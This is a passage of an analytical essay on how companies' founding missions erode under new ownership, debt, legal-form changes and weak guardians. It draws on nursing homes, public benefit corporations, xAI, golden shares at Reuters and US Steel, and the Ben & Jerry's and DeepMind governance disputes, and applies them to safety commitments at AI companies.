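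Some of the contrast between hospitals and nursing homes may also come from the researchers' methods. Without the correction for healthier patients, Gupta and colleagues would have reported a 2% increase in deaths instead of 11%. Joynt and colleagues found that the share of poor and minority patients stayed the same after conversion, which suggests a stable patient mix, but the hospitals could still have been admitting healthier patients.

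Ordinary for-profit ownership may also harm nursing homes. According to the review *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, American and Swedish studies found that some measures of quality fell after homes converted to for-profit ownership. Homes that converted from for-profit ownership generally improved afterwards, but they were already improving before, so the conversion can't account for all of the improvement.

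Outsiders seldom see an AI company's safety testing, so it is more like a nursing assistant's work than a hospital's published scores.

### Stock-market listing and loans to the poor

In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales used surveys in which employees of American companies rated whether managers' actions matched their words and whether managers behaved ethically. Companies with better ratings performed better, but the values that companies advertised had no apparent connection with performance. Publicly traded companies got lower ratings for integrity than private ones.

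Amoral drift would predict this. But listed companies are also usually larger, and employees of a large company have little chance to see whether the chief executive keeps her word. The companies had also volunteered for the surveys, hoping to make a list of the best employers, so the worst ones were probably missing. Ratings from the same company before and after its listing would be much better evidence.

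Most microfinance lenders began as charities that made tiny loans to poor people, and many later took commercial investment. Processing a loan and collecting the payments might cost $20, which is 20% of a $100 loan but only 2% of a $1,000 loan, so a lender can raise its profits by making larger loans to better-off customers.

Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch compared 346 lenders in *Microfinance Meets the Market* (2009) and found that commercial banks made larger loans than non-profits and had a smaller share of women among their customers. However, investors may have preferred lenders that already had richer customers. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm used 11 years of data in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010) and found that average loans had not grown across the industry, though larger loans were associated with both higher profits and higher costs. Growth in loan size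 would not prove that a lender had moved to richer customers, because a shopkeeper who has repaid her first loan may want a bigger one. These studies show that commercial lenders serve different people than non-profits do, but not that becoming commercial made a lender stop serving the poor.

### Companies that foundations own

Many large Danish companies belong to foundations, typically because a founder gave them the controlling shares. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that these companies survived longer, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less than other companies. In 2004, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed companies with foundation owners were no less profitable than other listed companies. These results are encouraging for founders who want patient owners, since a long horizon and little debt are roughly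 the opposite of private-equity ownership.

Founders can only give a foundation a company that has lasted long enough to be worth giving. Suppose half of all companies fail within 20 years, and founders hand over their shares only after that. Foundation-owned companies would then have an impressive survival record even if the foundations did nothing to help them survive. Comparing companies of the same age, size and industry reduces this problem, but it can't rule out that founders who give their companies to foundations also ran them more carefully.

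A company's survival also doesn't show that it would keep a costly promise. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that the entities controlling companies such as Novo Nordisk and Hershey have missions that closely match investors' interests. If the same is true of most Danish foundations, Thomsen's results show that a company without impatient owners can prosper, but provide little evidence about what happens when the mission costs investors a lot of money.

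### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Founders can adopt a protective legal form without giving their shares away. Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and many other states have similar forms. The rules differ enough to affect how well the form protects a founding commitment. Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026) is stricter than Delaware's law in several respects:

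| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Vote needed to give up the status | A majority of shares, unless the charter requires more (two-thirds before 2020) | Two-thirds of every class of shares |
| Who can sue to enforce the public benefit | Holders of 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, of $2 million worth if that is less | Holders of 2% of a class, any director, holders of 5% of a parent company, and anyone else the charter names |
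| Reporting | To shareholders, at least every two years | To shareholders every year, with a version for the public |
| Assessment against an outside standard | Not required | Required, but without an outside audit |

In 2020, Delaware made it easier for publicly held companies to become public benefit corporations, according to the Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025). The same amendments made it easier to give up that status. Fisch and Solomon write that this freedom raises the question of what value the law provides to a company. A commitment that a majority of shareholders can cancel mainly protects against directors and managers. It does little against shareholders who have changed their minds, or against a buyer who has acquired most of the shares.

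Under the rule on lawsuits, shareholders of a private Delaware company worth $1 trillion need $20 billion worth of shares between them before they can sue. Once the company is listed, they need only $2 million worth. Going public therefore lets many more people enforce the mission, though almost all of them would lose money if the company became more cautious.

Two options in Nevada law could make a founding commitment considerably stronger. Directors normally don't have to put any one interest ahead of the others, but they do if the company has stated that a specific public benefit takes priority. The charter can also give anyone the right to sue. Founders could write that safety comes first and name an independent research institute to enforce it, so that somebody without a financial interest could at least go to court. The institute could not win damages for a failure to pursue the benefit,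 and two-thirds of each class of shareholders could still remove the arrangement.

### Do investors avoid these companies?

If the legal form makes directors sacrifice profit, investors who care only about money should avoid companies that adopt it or pay less for their shares. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, examined early investment by venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope of a large payoff when they are sold or listed. They found that the form was gaining acceptance as an investment that can earn a reasonable return. They argued that the form might be a secondary factor in investors' decisions, and that investment would remain concentrated in small, new companies for some time.

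*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) covers a longer period and adds ordinary startups as a comparison. By the end of 2024, more than 6,000 public benefit corporations had registered in Delaware, about 1% of new corporations since 2013. Among companies founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of the public benefit corporations raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of the others. Excluding companies that converted later and controlling for year, industry and location narrowed the gap to 2.9 percentage points, still about half the average rate.

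The legal form probably didn't cause this gap. Founders who plan to raise venture capital may also be more likely to hear about new legal forms from their lawyers. Chen and Mezzanotti think the form helps founders with a mission find investors who share it. Venture funds with stated social aims were more likely to invest in these companies. When states restricted public pension funds from considering social or environmental goals, venture investment in local public benefit corporations fell. Individual startups had no control over those laws, so this fall is better evidence than the simple comparison.

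It is less reassuring for anyone relying on such investors to protect a mission, because their support can shrink when politics changes. New registrations peaked at about 700 in 2020 and fell to about 400 in 2023.

Nearly 80% of the startups that both raised venture capital and became public benefit corporations converted after the first investment. Venture investors can usually veto such a change, so most of them must have been content with it. They may have shared the mission, or they may have expected the new status to cost them nothing. The companies they backed did at least as well as others when investors sold their stakes, which fits either explanation. Neither team measured whether public benefit corporations treat the public any better than ordinary companies do, and Chen and Mezzanotti acknowledge that nothing guarantees such companies will operate differently.

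### How xAI gave up the status

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, adopted the protective legal form and soon dropped it. X.AI Corp. filed its articles of incorporation on 9 March 2023, according to Nevada's online business register (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). Peterson's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* reported that it was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form. xAI ended that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report on later state filings. The register entries cited here end in 2023, so the May 2024 date comes only from press accounts.

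xAI's commitment was weak from the start. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes the company's purpose, which is to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole." This wording doesn't mention AI or safety, and it comes almost exactly from Nevada's definition of a general public benefit, which every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. The law lets xAI's own board prepare the annual assessment of the company's compliance, as long as it follows an outside standard, although The Decoder wrote that an outsider would have to do it.

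Even so, giving up the status counts as erosion, because it removed a duty to consider the company's effects on the public and to publish a report about them. If xAI followed the law, at least two-thirds of every class of shareholders agreed to the change, so it was a renegotiation among people with money in the company. Their reasons are unclear, and they might have wanted more freedom to pursue profit or just less paperwork. It would help to know whether xAI ever published a benefit report and whether new investors asked for the change.

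Few people seem to have noticed when xAI reportedly stopped being a public benefit corporation. A year later, in May 2025, Sam Altman justified OpenAI's plan to become one partly by saying that xAI was one, in a statement that Chen and Mezzanotti quote. If a direct competitor could miss the change for a year, ordinary customers and staff were even less likely to notice it and punish xAI.

Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding promise when his own company, xAI, dropped its status as a benefit corporation. At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. He said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. By then xAI had merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. It was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon,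 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and an October report said it would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, a merger that ended that status would have needed approval from two-thirds of every class of its shareholders, which would have been an obstacle only if some of them objected.

### Which differences survive the problem of choice

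Of these results, the increase in deaths at nursing homes is the hardest to attribute to the kind of company that changes hands, because Gupta and colleagues accounted for the change in patients, compared each home with itself and found no decline before the change of owner. The evidence for a rise in hospital deaths in the 1980s and 1990s has some of the same strengths, but it depends on few patients, and the larger study from the 2000s found no such rise. The fall in venture investment after states restricted their pension funds is also hard to attribute to the kind of company involved, though it concerns who funds public benefit corporations and not how they behave. The gaps between listed and private companies, commercial and charitable lenders, and foundation-owned and other companies are probably real, but the change of form may have caused little of them.

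The best evidence of harm comes from companies that kept their legal form while their owners became more indebted and more eager for profit. In the largest study of a change in legal form, quality did not decline. The studies cover different industries and use different methods, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it gives some reason to worry more about an AI company that keeps its protective status while taking on heavy debt and impatient investors than about one that changes its status under patient owners.

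## Golden shares: what a veto has protected and what it has not

A golden share lets its holder veto a sale of the company even if every other shareholder wants it. Founders can use one to prevent what happened at nursing homes bought by private-equity firms, which got worse after the new owners pushed harder for profit. But some holders have allowed a sale, and others have lost their veto in court. Most golden shares also give the holder little say in the company's day-to-day spending.

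### How to design a veto

Ziel, an American company that makes clothes to order, has a fairly simple golden share. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) examines its charter and that of Creative Action Network, which sells artists' designs to support good causes. Both companies are "steward-owned", meaning that people involved in the business hold the votes. Outside investors can receive part of the profits but can't elect directors, and a foundation holds the golden share.

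The founders first have to decide which acts need the holder's consent. At these two companies, those acts include selling or liquidating the company, changing its stated public purpose and giving outsiders voting rights, so neither company can list ordinary voting shares on a stock exchange unless the holder agrees. A short list of acts is easy to apply, since anyone can recognise a sale. A longer one protects more, but the holder has to understand the business well enough not to block sensible changes.

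Ziel's charter allows the golden share to be held only by a trust, foundation or tax-exempt body whose decision-makers can't profit from their decisions. The Purpose Foundation, a Swiss organisation that promotes steward ownership, offers to hold such shares as a service, and its own charter obliges it to veto a sale. Thomas considers a fixed duty more dependable than discretion, because a change of staff can alter an organisation's judgement. But the foundation may have to refuse a good buyer. Purpose itself suggests that investors could get their money back through a sale to another steward-owned company with similar aims, but its duty to veto seems to forbid such a sale.

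The holder also needs money and information. Thomas worries that a foundation could raise its fees once a company depends on it. It may be worse for the mission if the foundation depends on fees from the companies it polices, since it then has a reason not to upset them. The holder needs less information if the veto covers only sales, because the company has to ask before selling, but a holder who is supposed to notice neglect of the mission needs regular reports and people who can understand them.

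Finally, the founders have to decide how the share can end. The holder of Ziel's share can veto changes to shareholders' rights, so the other shareholders can't vote the golden share away. An override clause would let a specified group, such as a supermajority of shareholders, remove it, and protection of the mission would then depend on that group. Even without such a clause, the veto could end if the foundation closed down. If Ziel couldn't find a suitable replacement, it might have to buy back the share, which would end the veto without a vote.

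By 2022, no court had ruled on the model as a whole, though Thomas expected Delaware's courts to uphold the veto. Ziel's founder had previously helped run Shapeways, a 3D-printing company that raised nearly $50 million, but she still struggled to find investors for Ziel who would accept limited returns and no votes. Only three seem to have joined.

Aghion and Bolton's model predicts this difficulty, because investors who get neither control nor a large enough return won't provide the money. An AI company that needs billions of dollars for computing power would probably find it even harder to get investors to accept such terms, unless they were desperate for its shares. Impact Terms lists other companies with this kind of golden share, including the German search engine Ecosia and the Finnish software company Sharetribe, but Triodos' *Characteristics of steward-ownership* describes steward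 ownership as still a niche.

### Vetoes that courts struck down

When European governments privatised state companies in the 1980s and 1990s, they often kept special rights in them. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2018) notes that some of these rights went beyond those of a majority shareholder. For example, the British government kept a golden share in BAA, which owned the country's international airports. The company needed the government's consent to sell an airport or wind itself up, and its articles barred anyone from acquiring more than 15% of the voting shares.

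The European Commission took several governments to court over such powers, arguing that they interfered with the free movement of capital between countries. In June 2002, the European Court of Justice ruled against France and Portugal but accepted Belgium's rules, according to European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on ‘golden shares’*. The court allowed special powers for reasons such as secure energy supplies, but only under conditions that Agence Europe's *Court of Justice confirms that "Golden Shares" and other restrictions* called rigorous.

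*The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (European Court of Justice, 2003) records the May 2003 ruling against Britain's golden share in BAA and Spain's powers over five companies, including Telefónica and Repsol. The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* reported that the ruling could also end golden shares in 24 other British companies. Davies thought the Commission was unlikely to challenge golden shares in defence-related companies such as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. According to Oxera, governments have since abolished many of their special rights.

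BAA's share price rose by less than 2% on news of the ruling. If investors had thought the golden share was the only obstacle to a lucrative takeover, the price should have risen more. But they may have expected the ruling, or doubted that anyone wanted to buy BAA at the time.

These cases concerned government powers, so they don't directly threaten a private foundation's share. But they show that founders can lose even a carefully drafted veto, because they don't control the law that makes it enforceable. A veto with a specific public purpose may be easier to defend than a general right to reject buyers.

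### The takeover that Reuters' trustees allowed

In 1941, the owners of the news agency Reuters adopted Trust Principles that commit it to integrity, independence and freedom from bias. Under the first principle, the company shall "at no time pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction". When Reuters listed its shares in London in 1984, its directors and shareholders wanted to protect these principles from new investors. According to Thomson Reuters, they formed a separate company, the Reuters Founders Share Company, to hold a single "Founders Share".

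There were about 1.4 billion ordinary shares at the end of 2007, according to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report on Form 20-F*. The holder of this £1 share could outvote all the other shareholders to stop a takeover, Press Gazette reported. This let the trustees who ran the Founders Share Company enforce the first principle as a limit on ownership.

In 2007, the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters for $17.6 billion. Press Gazette quoted a letter that expressed "deep concerns" about whether Reuters would keep its standards. The trustees still approved the deal that May (Wardell, *Reuters OKs $17.6 billion takeover by Thomson*). Reuters' shareholders approved it by a very large majority in March 2008 (Mail & Guardian, *Reuters shareholders back takeover by Thomson*, 2008). Soon afterwards, the Thomson family's holding company and its associates had about 54% of the votes in the combined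 company (The Baron, *Thomson family raises its stake*, 2008).

A company in which one family has most of the votes seems to be in the hands of "one interest". The trustees had a veto designed for this situation and chose not to use it. In The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013), their later chairman, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, said that they could have refused, but that Reuters would then have continued "down the drain". David Ure, a former executive director of Reuters, replied that the takeover may well have been right but that it was not a fire sale. If Ure was correct, Reuters could have survived a refusal, and the trustees could have demanded more in return for their consent.

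In return, Thomson promised to maintain the principles and the independent process for appointing trustees, according to the Irish Times' *Bid for Reuters clears hurdle*. The combined company, Thomson Reuters, at first had two parent companies with a Founders Share in each. When it gave up its London listing in 2009, one share disappeared and the other remained. The editor-in-chief told The Baron (2009) that the trustees had if anything become more engaged since the months before the takeover, though he had an obvious reason to reassure people. The Founders Share Company still exists, and Thomson Reuters (2026) announced a new chairman for it in January 2026.

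The trustees seem to have given up the limit on ownership to protect the other principles. By the definitions used for founding commitments, the first principle eroded through reinterpretation, since its wording stayed in place after an event it seems to forbid. Whether the trade worked depends on what happened to the journalism, and the survival of the trustees' powers is only indirect evidence of that. Comparing Reuters' editorial spending and its coverage of its owners' interests before and after 2008 would help.

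The trustees' bargaining position also shows how a veto can lose its force as a company weakens. If everyone thinks the company would fail without a buyer, a threat to refuse one is not believable, and the buyer has little reason to offer concessions even if the legal right to refuse is absolute. A founding commitment that depends on a veto may therefore be safest while the business is doing well, even though offers for it will then be higher.

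Ellemann-Jensen said he would recommend using the Founders Share if the Thomson family tried to sell the newsroom. Ure compared such powers to nuclear weapons, which are best left unused, and thought that a growing business protected Reuters' values better. He may be right that the threat alone deters bad offers. But if a veto is never used, the record can't show whether it deterred those offers or whether its holder would never have dared to use it.

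### The American government's share in US Steel

In 2025, the American government obtained a much broader veto. The Japanese company Nippon Steel had been trying to buy US Steel since December 2023, but President Biden had blocked the deal on national-security grounds. On 13 June 2025, President Trump's administration made its approval conditional on a security agreement, according to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025). The agreement gave the government a single "Class G" share, and US Steel's charter lists nearly a dozen things the company can't do without the president's approval.

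Holland and Alper reported that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the companies need consent to reduce or delay $14 billion of promised investment, move production or jobs out of the United States, or close plants before certain dates. These terms control more of how the business is run than Ziel's do. They also suggest a way to deal with gradual neglect, because the holder can check whether a company has spent a promised sum by a stated date.

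Nippon wanted the government's powers to expire, perhaps after three or four years. American officials insisted that the powers be permanent, according to The Spokesman-Review. The company had little choice because it needed permission for the purchase. A government could probably demand a similar veto over an AI company that needed its approval for a merger. Founders have the most freedom to create such a veto before they need to raise money.

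However, the holder of a permanent share can change. PublicSource found in company filings that Trump or someone he designates controls the share's powers while he is president, and that the Treasury and Commerce departments take over under anyone else. The share also lets the president appoint a director. A future administration could enforce the conditions strictly, ignore them or trade its consent for something unrelated to steel. Founders who want to protect a mission for decades would have to trust every future holder, which is presumably why Ziel's charter restricts who can hold its golden share.

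### Would public ownership of AI companies do the same job?

In 2026, politicians and companies debated giving the American public a stake in AI companies. The main proposals were for shares that earn money, not for a golden share that confers only a veto. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50% of each company's stock, payable in shares, which would give the public voting rights and board seats (Fortune, 2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the resulting fund (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). OpenAI discussed a 5% stake with the Trump administration. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) separates two aims that such plans can serve: sharing the gains from AI and strengthening public oversight.

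The two aims can conflict. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit a model's release. A 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion at OpenAI's November valuation, so the government, like employees with equity, would lose money if a delayed release lowered the company's value. With a 50% stake, it would lose ten times as much. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that Norway's large holdings in oil companies made its government more reluctant to act on climate change.

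A golden share with no claim on profit would avoid this conflict. But the government would still not be a reliable guardian of the mission, because an administration may care more about jobs or beating China than about careful testing. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected that Sanders's plan would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counted 40 companies in which Washington already owned stakes and saw no plan to give up those stakes.

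### Neglect that never needs approval

Etsy began as an online marketplace for handmade goods and had an unusually strong social mission. It took venture capital and went public in 2015. Two years later, after investors complained about slow sales growth, the board dismissed the chief executive. Etsy then disbanded the team that oversaw its social mission and let its certification as a socially responsible company lapse, and users complained that mass-produced goods were flooding the site. By September 2021, its share price had risen by more than 2,100% since the new chief executive took over.

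Thomas uses Etsy to explain why founders want golden shares. A share like Ziel's would have let a foundation block Etsy's 2015 listing, and the later pressure from the stock market might never have arisen. But if Etsy's managers had lost interest in the mission for some other reason, the foundation could not have stopped them from disbanding the team or admitting mass-produced goods, because neither step required a sale or a change to the charter.

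The same applies to safety work at an AI company. Suppose it spends $100 million a year on safety testing and cuts this by 10% every year. After five years it spends $59 million, although no single cut looked dramatic. It can also neglect safety without cutting anything. If the testing budget stays at $100 million while total spending grows from $1 billion to $10 billion, the proportion spent on testing falls from 10% to 1%. Neither change involves a sale, so a foundation with a veto over sales could not block it.

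Founders could extend the veto to cover gradual neglect of safety, for example by requiring the holder's consent before safety spending falls below 5% of the total. The holder could then block cuts below that level, much as US Steel needs approval to invest less than it promised. Thomas proposes a related scheme in which a charter sets measurable social targets and investors gain more power over the company if it misses them. He warns that companies could manipulate the figures, so an outside expert may have to check them, and that people may disagree about which spending serves the mission. Such disagreement would be a serious problem in AI, where work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can count as safety research or as product development. A company could therefore satisfy a spending rule by relabelling its product engineers as safety researchers.

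A golden share can even make neglect harder to correct. In Ziel's structure, neither the foundation nor investors who care about the mission can remove managers who ignore it. Thomas therefore thinks the model protects managers well from investors but offers little assurance about how managers will behave. If the foundation's only important power is to refuse a sale, a company may abandon its mission for years without proposing a sale that the foundation could block. A body with the power to replace the directors could intervene during that time.

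## Independent boards and trusts: Ben & Jerry's, DeepMind, Hershey and Novo Nordisk

When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream maker, in 2000, it agreed in writing to share power with a board of independent directors. These directors guarded the company's mission and could intervene in its everyday conduct, which the holder of a golden share usually can't do. They eventually fought the company's owner in public and lost most of what they fought for. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI lab, also asked for protection when they sold to Google in 2014, but they got largely informal protection and never had a guardian strong enough to start such a fight.

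### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and kept control after it went public in 1984, through shares with extra votes. By 1999 the share price had dropped nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever became the only shareholder, on terms that Fried and Reiter describe in detail:

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Board seats | Nine of the 11 directors were independent and chose their own successors. Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked. |
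| Chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Operations, finance and anything not given to the board | Unilever |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility", but had to work with the chief executive |
| Brand | The board could block any use or licensing of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity |
| Charity | The board divided up the company's donations, which had to continue for at least ten years |

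Unilever therefore held the residual control rights, and the board held some exceptions to them. The boundary between their powers was unclear from the start. Closing a factory, for example, is an operational decision, but it also hurts a town the social mission was meant to help. The board also had to rely on employees who all reported, directly or indirectly, to a chief executive Unilever had chosen.

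The agreement let the mission evolve as long as it stayed consistent with the company's "historical social mission". The company's articles described that mission as progressive but "nonpartisan".

### Twenty years without a public fight

Until 2021 the two sides settled their disputes in private. Ben & Jerry's named flavours after progressive causes and posted political messages. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to a lawsuit the board filed years later, it objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open. If that account is accurate, the board protected something that a golden share like Ziel's would not have covered. Donations to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation also continued after the ten-year obligation ended, and were about $5 million a year by 2025.

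Unilever may have tolerated Ben & Jerry's activism less because of the board's legal powers than because activism helped sell ice cream. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (Van den Hoek, 2025) traces much of the company's early success to its political image. When the owner of Häagen-Dazs tried to keep Ben & Jerry's out of shops, the founders campaigned as underdogs, and the publicity helped them reach the national market. Relations with Unilever were never as calm as they looked from outside, as the directors considered suing it more than once during these years.

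### The decision on Israel

Since the late 1980s an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream. He sold it in Israel and in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Activists began pressing the board about sales in the territories around 2014. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements, and that October an amendment removed the territories from Zinger's licence. He kept selling there. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so he probably could not have stopped without leaving Israel altogether.

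In July 2021, when Anuradha Mittal chaired the board, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence saying the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to that sentence and told NBC so.

The board's right to make this decision is debatable. Its power over the trademark explicitly covered licensing. But Fried and Reiter argue that the historical mission was about things like sustainable farming and charity, that a position on this conflict could hardly be nonpartisan, and that in 2000 the company had agreed to help Unilever sell its ice cream in Israel. The agreement was fairly clear about who could block a licence but vague about what counted as a good enough reason. Hart's coal contract, which didn't mention ash, had the same kind of gap.

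Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by handing over everything he needed to run the business, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew name and the right to register Arabic versions. He couldn't use the English trademarks, but he no longer needed a licence, which the board could have refused to renew.

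The board sued Unilever in July 2022, after the transfer had gone through. The two sides settled that December, so no court decided whether the transfer was lawful. Unilever promised to make two payments of $2.5 million to human-rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's approval, and to buy from a Palestinian almond cooperative. A later amendment set the almond purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

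The settlement's unclear terms soon led to another dispute. Unilever could not "unreasonably" withhold approval of the groups Mittal chose. It rejected her first two choices, both of which supported boycotting Israel, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the rejections were reasonable. She then chose two more groups with similar views, which Unilever also rejected. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had also blocked the board's statements about Israel and failed to pay the almond farmers. Unilever denied the claims.

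### How the owner replaced the directors

Unilever had already announced that it would spin off its ice-cream brands, and the Magnum Ice Cream Company became Ben & Jerry's new owner in December 2025. The founders' lawyers had given the independent directors strong protection against removal, but apparently not against new rules about who could be a director. Instead of using the removal procedure, Magnum changed the bylaws so that nobody could serve for more than nine years, counting years already served, which made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees.

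The directors asked a federal court to undo this, but in August Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments.

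The merger agreement said that Ben & Jerry's could ask a court to stop a breach. But if the independent directors can't speak for the company in court, only managers appointed by the owner can, and the owner is the party most likely to commit the breach. Founders who want a mission guardian to be able to sue should name it in the agreement as having that right and specify who pays its lawyers.

A few days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen says the company added the directors improperly, while its spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) lists their experience in civil rights, free speech, and environmental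 and social justice, so they aren't obviously people who would let the mission lapse. It would be more informative than their backgrounds to know whether they ever refuse something Magnum wants.

The old foundation says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum calls this a "mischaracterization" (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*), and had said in July that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation, and Magnum alleges that she was abusive and discriminatory (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). If the allegation is true, the owner had a nonpolitical reason to want her gone, but that wouldn't explain why the other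 directors had to leave.

Brady reports that sales grew by 9% in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who care about the founders' politics could have switched brands, but evidently too few did to stop the growth. So far, the owner seems to have lost little by taking control of the board.

In 2025, van den Hoek judged that formal control through board seats had been "surprisingly resilient", far more so than contractual promises about how the business would run. That was fair at the time, but within a year all the independent directors she was writing about had gone. Board seats may still be the stronger protection, since that control lasted 25 years, but it failed once the owner was willing to rewrite the rules and defend itself in court.

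### DeepMind's informal protection

DeepMind's founders asked Google for an ethics board when they sold the lab in January 2014, and Google agreed. Demis Hassabis, the lab's chief executive, said in an interview a year later that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. But Google did not publish the board's membership, and there is no public record of the board stopping anything.

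The founders then spent several years negotiating for more legal independence, including a structure like those non-profits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it, and that a body of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. By then the founders had little to bargain with, because they had already sold the lab and it depended on Google for money and computing power. Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, had settled the division of powers before Unilever took over, when it could still have refused to sell.

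Google did publish a broader promise in 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Its AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It deleted that list in February 2025. The blog post about the new principles, which Hassabis co-wrote, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. He had once presented the ban on military use as a condition of selling his company. Either his view of the world had changed, or his position at Google had made the old view hard to keep, or both, and we can't tell which from the public record.

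The change soon had practical consequences. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI in classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes a failed internal campaign to prevent the deal and recounts Hassabis insisting that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That could be literally true if he meant since 2025, but not if he meant since 2018, when many of the objectors would have formed their idea of what Google had promised.

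Those people had no contract to enforce, so they could only argue or leave. A Google director resigned in June, calling the decision "unavoidable", according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind over its military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that she was concerned about current uses of AI, not a speculative catastrophe. EconoTimes cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to.

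Google is large enough to replace a few people who resign on principle, whereas more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit together in November 2023.

Compared with DeepMind's founders, the Ben & Jerry's directors benefited considerably from having a written agreement. By their account, they saved a factory. They also won promises worth millions of dollars and kept their seats for a quarter of a century. But the commercial incentives also differed. Activism probably helped sell ice cream for much of that time, whereas refusing military work offers Google no obvious commercial benefit and could make an enemy of the American government. A detailed agreement in 2014 might have delayed the Pentagon deal or forced Google to argue for it in court, but I am not confident that it could have prevented the deal.

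### The case that guardians may do too much

Fried and Reiter think Ben & Jerry's shows that mission guardians can be too strong as well as too weak, whereas most critics worry about weakness. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because they answer to nobody but themselves.

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians have no financial reason to pursue the mission well. Profit is easy to measure, so shareholders can reward directors for increasing it, but nobody can write a pay scheme for "benefiting humanity" or "eliminating injustice". If investors also can't remove the guardians, the guardians have no reason to fear the consequences of pursuing the mission badly. They may adopt an unusual reading of it, misjudge how much power they have, or care more about taking a stand than about what it achieves. Guardians can then hurt investors and also set back their own cause,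 which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

They think this has happened twice. In the Ben & Jerry's case, Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a short period around the announcement, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and Zinger got a permanent right to do what the directors had tried to stop. At OpenAI, the board put investors' money at risk by dismissing Altman, and he returned while most of the directors left.

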